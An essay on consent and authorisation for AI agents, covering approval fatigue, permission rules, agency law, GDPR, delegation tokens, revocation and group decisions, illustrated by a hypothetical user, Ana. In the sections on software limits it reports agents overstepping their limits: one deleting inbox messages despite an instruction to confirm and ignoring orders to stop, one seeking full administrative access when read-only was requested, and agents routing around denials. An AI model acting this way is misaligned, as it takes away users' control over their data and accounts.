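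In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most of the requests are probably for safe commands. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

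The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana would. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, and since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans.

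A check like this might protect Ana from disaster better than she would herself by the fiftieth request. But when it lets an action through, Ana has not approved that action. Her permission has to come from her original instruction, or from her decision to use the check in place of her own approval. That decision gives broad permission if she chose the setting knowing what it does, but much less if she found it already switched on and closed the notice.

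People may approve actions that go beyond an agent's tasks even when they are not fatigued. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its tasks, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of those that went beyond its tasks, although 18 requests were unlikely to have tired them.

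Some of those approvals were probably sincere. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight. Someone who reads that request and says yes has authorised the call, although Yan counts it as overreach because it was not part of the task.

People also approve things because the request gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. These numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because people seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong.

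Better requests seem to help. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24 per cent when they saw one that gave more facts and was organised around consequences. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts, since participants approved 32.5 per cent when they saw the same facts in a chronological log. The difference between the log and the consequence-based prompt could be due to chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A better request to Ana than "Submit this form?" would tell her that the form commits her to 24 months of payments and how much it would cost to leave early.

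### Giving permission in advance

Ana could avoid most of the questions by telling the assistant to do whatever the move requires. People can validly give others wide discretion, as they do when they appoint someone to manage their finances. But Ana has to understand roughly how much discretion she is giving. If she is thinking of boxes and a van, and the assistant interprets her instruction to include signing two-year contracts and selling her furniture, her permission is too vague to count as informed consent to the contracts or the sale.

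*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently expand what an agent may do. For example, a rule that lets a coding agent run Python without asking lets it run any program it writes in Python, though the user may think they have approved only one tool. Ana could likewise approve more than she intends if she taps "always allow" when the assistant wants to send a form to one removal firm.

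Rules about consequences might be easier to understand. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40 per cent of overreach, compared with about 60 per cent among people who decided on every action.

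Approval fatigue cannot easily explain this, because the group with rules answered fewer requests. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The result is tentative, partly because Yan added some participants to this group later without assigning them at random.

Asking Ana to approve a plan seems more promising. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes and only 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions. The difference suggests that people think harder about one proposal for a whole task, though it may only mean that plans give them more to disagree with. In the plan, Ana could allow up to £1,200 for removals, let three firms see her inventory, keep her health private and require a separate yes for any contract longer than a month. The assistant would then have her own words for much of what it had to infer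 in the table. It would still need to ask when something unexpected came up, and to judge whether the answer was worth the interruption.

### What agency law would let it infer

Courts have long had to interpret vague instructions given to human agents. In the law of agency, a principal authorises an agent to act on her behalf and under her control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, both parties must agree to the arrangement.

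A principal can give an agent authority expressly or by implication. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent with an urgent task, easy access to FedEx and no directions about how to do the task. The agent probably has implied authority to use FedEx, even though it is expensive. But an agent has actual authority for an act only if it reasonably believes that the principal's permission covers it.

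In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) sets out the duties that come with this authority. An agent must follow lawful instructions, stay within its authority, tell the principal what she would want to know, and act loyally for her benefit. It must reasonably infer her wishes from her "manifestations", meaning the words and conduct that convey them, and must sometimes ask her to clarify.

Agency law therefore allows inference, but the inference must start from something Ana conveyed, such as her instruction to sort out the move. Her late-night property searches don't qualify because she addressed them to nobody.

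An agent who knows more can reasonably read more into the same words. A stranger helping Ana move could not reasonably believe that he was allowed to sell her piano, but an assistant that had read ten years of her complaints about it perhaps could. Taken far enough, this would let a vague instruction and a detailed profile together authorise almost anything. The duty to seek clarification and the duty of loyalty both limit this. Under the duty of loyalty, for example, an assistant whose provider earned a commission from the broadband company could not interpret Ana's silence about contracts in the provider's favour.

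Agency law can also bind someone who did not authorise a particular act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent has ostensible, or apparent, authority if the principal leads someone else to believe that the agent may act for her and that person reasonably relies on this belief. If Ana tells the removal firm that her assistant handles everything, the firm may be able to hold her to a contract that she had privately told the assistant not to sign. This authority comes from what she told the firm, so the assistant could not gain it by accurately predicting her wishes. The law also recognises agency of necessity in a few narrow situations, without requiring the principal's consent.

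Scholars disagree about whether any of this applies to software. Kolt notes that the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which makes Ana's assistant her tool. Some scholars reply that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when people use it like one. This could protect Ana, because she could argue that the assistant exceeded its authority. But the removal firm would then need someone else to pay for the broken promise. If the agent were human, the firm might be able to sue that person, but the assistant has no money, so the firm would have to pursue the provider.

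### Contracts made without the user's knowledge

American laws on electronic commerce mostly treat software as a tool. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Massachusetts's version (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*), two electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If Ana lived in Boston, her assistant and the broadband company's agent could commit her to a 24-month contract while she slept.

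The act's drafters assumed that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, though they left courts room to reconsider if programs learned to act autonomously. The rule protects the other party, who usually can't tell whether a person looked at an order before a computer sent it. The rule doesn't require Ana to have agreed to the particular terms, so there is no need to infer that she did. Ordinary contract law still applies, so Ana might have a defence such as fraud.

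But a contract that binds Ana to the broadband company does not show that she permitted her assistant to sign it. She might have to pay the company and still have a legitimate complaint against the assistant's provider.

### The GDPR's standard

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a much stricter standard for consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative act. She must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. The United Kingdom kept this standard after it left the European Union. The GDPR governs the use of personal data, so it applies when the assistant's provider shares Ana's inventory, but it does not determine whether anyone may sell her sofa.

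"Sort out my move" is an affirmative statement, but it is probably not specific or informed enough to be consent to every use of Ana's data. Consent must cover particular purposes, and Ana needs to know at least which organisation wants her data and why. When she gave the instruction, the assistant had not yet chosen any firms. Details about her back are health data, and a company that relies on consent to use them needs that consent to be explicit.

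A prediction that Ana would agree is even weaker as consent. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under the GDPR, and neither would a pattern in her messages. She has not performed the affirmative act that the law requires, even if the prediction correctly identifies a specific purpose and is based on what she would say if fully informed. She also could not withdraw a prediction, because her refusal would only be new evidence for updating it.

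Companies do not always need consent under the GDPR. A removal firm can use Ana's address to prepare a quote she requested, because the law also permits processing that is necessary for a contract or for steps she requests before entering one. This legal basis does not cover using her inventory to advertise insurance, and it is not enough on its own for processing her health data.

### Putting limits into software

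Ana could tell the assistant to ask before it pays for anything, but an agent can fail to follow an instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Having the bank or shop enforce Ana's limits is more reliable. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, observes that an agent's actions often can't be told apart from its user's, so a bank might see only that "Ana" has logged in. South recommends that agents be identifiable as separate from their users and prove what those users have delegated to them.

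To do this, Ana would log in to an authorisation server and approve the permissions her assistant has requested. The server would issue a token, a digitally signed credential that names Ana and her assistant and lists what the assistant may do. It might allow payments to removal firms of up to £1,200 until 30 June. The assistant would present the token with each payment, and the bank would refuse anything outside those limits, however confident the assistant was that Ana would approve. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that such tokens would also reduce disputes over apparent authority, because the other party could check what the agent may do.

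A bank can easily check an amount or a date, but not whether a removal firm is "reputable" or the piano is "worth moving", so the assistant would still have to judge those. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) makes a related criticism of OAuth, the usual system for granting one program access to another. OAuth's standard permissions, called scopes, are either on or off, so they can't express a condition such as deleting Ana's inventory after preparing a quote.

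Tokens also limit access more easily than purpose. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the workspace they had allowed. The agents were also designed to look for another route when someone denied a request. If Ana refused to let one firm see her inventory, her assistant might send it to a price-comparison site instead. If she objected to anyone seeing what she owns, the assistant would have followed the wording of her refusal but still done what she objected to.

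In 2026 Anthropic reported that a user had asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent had tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the attempt. A record of what the user had permitted would not have stopped the agent unless something outside the agent compared each action with the request.

Records still help show what happened, but they can mislead. Kadaboina built a system that logged which version of a company's terms each user had accepted, and found that the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He proposes that agents instead keep "proof of adherence", a record of how they understood each clause and, before every action, which clause they considered and why they went ahead. But the agent would be writing its own evidence, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The record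 would also show what the assistant accepted for Ana, which may differ from anything she accepted herself.

Even a perfect token would carry only Ana's permission. If the assistant logs in to her account with an online shop to buy boxes, the shop may object. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that an emerging standard in the American case *Amazon v. Perplexity* would require authorisation from both the user and the platform. They argue that people should ordinarily be able to use agents for anything they may do themselves online. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would protect such use only for agents that meet security and accountability standards, and only while the user can revoke the agent's access.

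### When Ana changes her mind

Suppose a month later Ana's daughter takes a job abroad, and Ana writes to her assistant, "Stop, I'm not going." The assistant stops at once, but the agents it has instructed may carry on.

One reason is how companies check tokens. A bank can ask the server that issued a token whether it is still valid, in which case Ana's cancellation takes effect immediately. Or it can check the signature and expiry date itself, which is quicker but means a cancelled token may work until it expires. Developers can make tokens expire after a few minutes, but then an agent on a long task has to keep renewing them, and someone has to make sure cancelling also stops the renewals.

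Delegation between agents adds further problems. If the assistant shares its token with the broadband company's agent, that agent gets powers it doesn't need. If that agent gets a separate token instead, the new token may keep working after the assistant's is cancelled, unless the designers linked the two. South warns that agents can create chains of authorisation with no clear way to narrow the permission at each step. If the assistant copies its £1,200 spending limit into tokens for three other agents, they could together spend £3,600 unless every payment counts towards a shared total.

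Ana may not even know which agents to stop. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and warn that one instruction can set off a long chain of actions, and that responsibility becomes harder to trace at each step. The logs needed to trace it may belong to another company. Designers could require every token to identify the token it came from and every service to check the whole chain, but all the companies involved would have to run compatible systems and keep them connected.

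Revoking permission also doesn't undo what the agents have already done. The five removal firms still have Ana's addresses and the list of her belongings. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of her data unlawful, though she can often ask companies to delete it. The broadband contract continues until she ends it under its terms or finds a legal ground to get out of it. Whether she gets her £400 deposit back depends on the removal firm's terms, which the assistant accepted and she has never read.

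## Whose consent is needed when an action affects many people?

Suppose now that Ana and her brother Leo inherited the flat and own half each, and that a student called Mia rents the spare room until June. Ana wants to sell, understands the terms and tells her assistant to go ahead. Her consent is valid, but it releases the assistant only from its duties to her. The assistant still has a duty to Leo not to sell his half without his consent.

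A better model of Ana would not help, because even a perfect one would contain only what she believes about her brother Leo, and she may be wrong about him. The assistant could also model Leo and predict that he would agree, but that would be hypothetical consent, and the assistant can ask him instead.

In many legal systems an owner can sell a flat without the tenant's agreement, but the buyer takes over the lease. Mia therefore has no say over the sale, but nobody may move her out before June unless she agrees. Ana's neighbour of thirty years has no say over the sale or Mia's move, although the sale may upset her far more than it upsets Leo, who lives abroad and never visits. A system that only added up the effects on everyone would give the neighbour more weight than Leo. To work out whose consent it needs, the assistant has to know which acts each person has a right to block.

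### Vetoes, totals and averages

Some decisions belong to several people. Suppose Ana shares a staircase with two other owners, Ben and Chloe, and the three use an AI system to manage it. The system has estimated how much each would gain or lose from two ways of helping Ana with the stairs. A lift would take a strip of Chloe's kitchen, while a stairlift, a seat that runs along the banister, would take nothing from anyone.

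| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | +10 | +6 | −7 | 9 |
| Stairlift | +3 | +2 | +1 | 6 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system maximises the total, it builds the lift, which Chloe would refuse. If everyone has to agree, it installs the stairlift.

Requiring everyone's consent protects Chloe's kitchen, but it also favours whatever already exists, because she can veto changes that hardly concern her. If she disliked the look of the stairlift and rated it −1, Ana would have to keep climbing the stairs. Chloe could also pretend to object until the others paid her.

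Vetoes become more of a problem as groups grow. If each person has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, three people all agree 86 per cent of the time, fifty people 8 per cent, and a hundred people less than 1 per cent. The millions of users of a language model could never unanimously approve any design for it, including its current design.

Adding up the numbers avoids the veto but assumes that one of Ana's points is worth the same as one of Chloe's. Chloe's choices can't establish that. Doubling all her numbers would leave her ranking of the options unchanged, but the lift's total would fall to 2 and the stairlift's would rise to 7. So the system's choice between the lift and the stairlift depends on how somebody decides to compare people.

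Averaging can also produce a result that nobody chose. Suppose Chloe wants to pay nothing into a monthly repair fund, Ana wants everyone to pay £60, and Ben wants everyone to pay £240. The average is £100. The owners might accept £100 as a fair compromise, but they would still have to agree to it.

### How much do people disagree about AI?

Developers of widely used language models face the staircase problem on a much larger scale. They usually fit a single reward model to many people's ratings, so each answer gets one score for everybody. The harm this does depends on how much people disagree.

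For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples designed to match the British and American censuses. Each participant described how an AI should behave and was then asked to hold six conversations, two of them about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ghafouri and colleagues later searched these ratings for inconsistencies.

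Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a few people choosing a model for everyone else. They drew groups of 10 to 100 participants, found the model each group rated highest, and measured how well it suited the wider population. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model, and groups drawn only from men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better on average than the choices of representative groups of the same size, but suited non-white people less well, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white groups.

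Nor was any model chosen most of the time. In the American sample, people chose the best-performing model 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Those who preferred another answer might still have been content with this model's, so the figure doesn't show that they would have refused it. The models date from 2023 and were instructed to keep answers to about 50 words, so the results for current models may differ.

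The participants' own descriptions of how AI should behave show more about what they disagreed on. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified the values in all 1,500 answers, which averaged 40 words. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49 per cent of answers, followed by friendly, caring help at 23 per cent, and usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each.

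Even the people who asked for truth did not all want the same thing. Most used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Among those who did explain, some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. One model could hardly please all of them. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

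Other requests conflicted openly. About 15 per cent of participants mentioned how human an AI should seem. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to seem human, 33 per cent did not, and the rest had mixed views. One participant thought "a false compassion would go a long way", while another called human-like AI "very creepy". About 11 per cent mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or help with. Of these, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent opposed them, often because they saw them as censorship.

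These percentages are rough. People wrote whatever came to mind, so the 51 per cent who didn't mention truth would not necessarily accept lies. Two researchers who classified the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that the sample underrepresents Africa, South America and Asia. But the answers show that some people want what others reject.

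Developers can settle some of these conflicts by letting people choose. Ana can have a chatty assistant and Chloe a curt one, and neither needs the other's permission. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that developers consider personalising models, and 12 per cent of the participants asked for customisation. Personalisation works less well for guardrails, which often protect someone outside the conversation. If Ana asks for a letter that would trick Mia into leaving before June, she can't waive Mia's protection by changing a setting.

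### Could a simulated public vote?

Surveys are slow and expensive, and Kirk and colleagues note that the cost encourages developers to simulate human raters with language models. Developers can simulate a public in the same way, by giving a model information about many people, asking it to answer as each of them, and counting the answers.

The interview-based agents that supporters of patient preference predictors cite are an ambitious way to simulate a vote. The predicted total can be more accurate than the agents' predictions about individuals, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

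Suppose 600 of 1,000 people would vote yes, and the agents correctly predict the votes of 68 per cent of the people on each side. The simulation then predicts 536 yes votes, which gives the right winner but too small a margin.

Mistakes that all go in one direction are more dangerous. Suppose 450 people would vote yes and 550 would vote no. A simulation that was right about every yes voter but mistook 200 of the no voters for supporters would be right about 80 per cent of people, yet it would predict a win for yes by 650 to 350. Language models make mistakes of this kind. GPT-4o predicted that people in general would choose gambles more rationally than they did. Molinaro and colleagues found that copies of the same model behaved much alike, and simulating more people would not remove an error that the simulated people share.

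Language models may be more useful for summarising what real people have written. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used one to classify the PRISM answers. On a sample that both researchers also classified, the model agreed with the first researcher (kappa of 0.55) slightly more than the second researcher did. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the first researcher had seen the model's results before she finished her own classification.

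Even a simulation that always predicted the exact total would not be a vote. If the staircase system reported that the owners would have chosen the lift by two to one, Chloe could fairly reply that nobody had asked her. She would have lost the chance to persuade Ben, who might have changed his mind after seeing her kitchen. The owners would also have no ballots to recount if they doubted the result. Ana could still use the prediction before a real vote to learn that her proposal would take up part of Chloe's kitchen, and then think of another one.

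### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers should base how an AI treats people on principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. Even if somebody found that theory, reasonable people would still disagree, and a powerful AI that followed it would impose it on those who rejected it. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles.

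One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, leave many of an AI's decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance but have less support. People can also use the same word and mean different things by it, as PRISM participants did when they asked for truth. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed substantially on what these meant. The largest share of them came from companies.

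A second way uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. If the three owners didn't know which of them struggled with the stairs and which would lose part of a kitchen, they might agree that a lift could go ahead only if the others fully compensated whoever lost space. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and might want it to allow for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. This method helps identify fair rules, but the agreement is hypothetical, so it doesn't give Chloe a say.

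The third is to combine people's views, either by adding them up continuously or by having people discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel points out that no method of combining rankings is free of problems. Suppose the owners have £3,000 to spend and rank three projects:

| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Roof | Garden | Bike store |
| Ben | Garden | Bike store | Roof |
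| Chloe | Bike store | Roof | Garden |

Two of the three owners prefer the roof to the garden, two prefer the garden to the bike store, and two prefer the bike store to the roof, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the owners vote on two projects and then put the winner against the third, whoever chooses the first pair can decide the result. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this problem in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking breaks at least one of a few reasonable-looking conditions.

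Gabriel still sees value in voting. He argues that when people actively endorse principles through a democratic process, this can give the principles a legitimacy that showing they are justified does not. He suggests that AI systems making decisions on a national or international scale may need such endorsement.

### Is losing a vote a way of consenting?

Suppose the owners really do vote, and the lift wins by two to one. Chloe voted against it, so it would be strange to say she consented to losing part of her kitchen.

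The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks the same is true of democracy in general. In *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* (2019), he argues against Carol Gould's suggestion that democratic institutions could serve as a means of informed consent. The law professor Ilya Somin quotes Brennan's comparison with buying an amplifier in *Real Government Doesn't Have "the Consent of the Governed"* (2016), an article for the libertarian publisher FEE. A dealer sends Brennan an amplifier only if he orders one, but a government applies its laws to him whether he votes for them, votes against them or stays at home. His vote almost never changes the result, and he has no reasonable way to leave.

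Democratic choices also fall short of the standard for informed consent. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) notes that patients must know something about their options, whereas voters rarely get to vote on a particular policy. Somin adds that people have little reason to study the issues when one vote matters so little. A patient can at least use what she learns about an operation to refuse it.

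One reply is that people consent to the procedure in advance. If Chloe bought her flat knowing that a majority of owners could approve building works, she accepted the risk of being outvoted, provided the rules also covered works inside her home. John Locke argued similarly that anyone who has expressly or tacitly consented to the social contract must obey the state's laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Chloe's consent is fairly convincing because she could have bought a flat elsewhere. Somin denies that living in a country counts as consent to its government, since most people can't easily move. With AI, Ana can likewise read a provider's terms and choose another provider. But if Leo uses an AI to decide whether to renew Mia's lease, Mia hasn't signed up for anything and can't opt out.

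### Authority without everyone's consent

A stronger reply is that Chloe did not consent, but her consent was not needed. When people need a common decision and disagree about it, somebody will not get what they want. A fair procedure gives each person an equal part in deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of political authority describes one version of this view, in which a democratic assembly pools all citizens' rights to take part in decisions, so citizens treat one another as equals by complying with its decisions. If Chloe blocked the lift after a fair vote, she would be giving her own view more weight than Ana's and Ben's together.

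On this view, a decision can be legitimate but wrong. Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate without being just, so Chloe could accept that the owners had the right to decide and still argue that they decided badly. Peter, a philosopher who defends democratic procedures as a way to respect people's different values, requires the process to be fair both politically and in how it handles knowledge. A vote might fail that test if Ana's assistant had flattered Ben into agreeing, even if everyone's ballot counted equally.

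Somin grants that a government without consent may be legitimate because of the good it does. He thinks such a government should face a heavier burden of proof, and that local decisions are better because people can escape them more easily. For AI, this supports letting individuals decide whatever doesn't need a common rule.

Joseph Raz defends authority without relying on voting. He argues that a person normally has authority over others if they would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, to follow that person's directions than to rely on their own judgement. On this test, a very capable AI might gain authority over the three owners without asking them, because it was better at working out what they had reason to do. A. John Simmons objects to similar arguments about the state by pointing out that Amnesty International does good work but can't make you pay membership dues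 unless you have joined. The same objection would apply to the AI. Defenders of the state answer that people can't treat each other justly without common rules, such as rules about property, and that somebody has to set them. This does little to justify an AI's authority, because the owners can set the rules for their staircase themselves.

A fair procedure also has limits. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the group and that are not easily outweighed by adding up other people's gains. The owners may vote on the colour of the stairwell, but they may not vote to sell Ana's home, even if all the others would gain. It is harder to say whether a majority may take some of Chloe's kitchen, though many legal systems would at least require the others to compensate her.

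An appeal to fair procedure helps only those who have used one. A developer that trains its model on ratings from a perfectly representative sample has good information about what people want, but it has not given them a vote. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and proper behaviour for a worldwide audience. Kirk and colleagues observe that effective participation requires people to be heard as well as asked. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for their opinions, but taking part gave them no power to make any developer act on those opinions. An elected body or a citizens' assembly would have a better claim to decide for others if developers had to follow its decisions and the people affected could challenge those decisions.
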